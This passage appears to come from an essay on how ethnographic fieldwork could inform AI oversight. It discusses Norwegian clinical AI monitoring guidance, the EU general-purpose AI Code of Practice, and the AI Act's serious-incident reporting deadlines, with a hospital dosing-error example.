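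Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, says in its guide *Logging and incident management* that monitoring medical devices includes collecting and evaluating user feedback. Its measures for monitoring AI in clinics also include reporting misuse of a system and problems with its output. A fieldworker could supply both kinds of report, including reports of misuse that staff regard as normal.

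The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives more room to qualitative research. Companies that sign agree to gather information about risks, by methods such as interviews with ordinary people and "participatory research methods" that examine a model's effects on them. They also agree to use this information in designing their model evaluations, so field findings can inform tests. They may describe a risk in words such as "moderate" instead of a number. The suggested methods for monitoring after release include regular dialogue with the people affected and support for independent research.

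But the code lists interviews and participatory research only as examples, so a company could sign it, do some web searches and a literature review, and never speak to a user. The code is also about systemic risks, which are broadly large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Pressure on one woman to send an apology wouldn't qualify, though evidence that a chatbot was helping people across Europe coerce their relatives might.

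Under the code, a company normally can't delay independent model evaluators from publishing their findings for more than 30 business days after it learns of them. Fieldworkers would benefit from the same protection and could ask for it in their access agreements with hospitals or laboratories.

Under the AI Act, companies will also have to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several listed harms. "Indirectly" matters for fieldwork because it can include injuries that happen through people's actions. For example, software might record the wrong dose, a doctor might sign the record without reading it, and a nurse might give the drug. A log may contain the dose and the signature, but an ethnographer who knew the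 ward could explain why nobody caught the error.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires a company to report an incident once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The report is due within 15 days of when the company or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, or within 10 days if somebody has died. If the note-taker is itself a medical device, the duty under this article is narrower. No ethnographer can complete a study in 15 days, but one already on the ward may have months of dated notes about how the doctors sign. If she tells the hospital about an injury it hadn't noticed, she may also start the reporting period, so she and the hospital should agree beforehand whom she will tell and how quickly.
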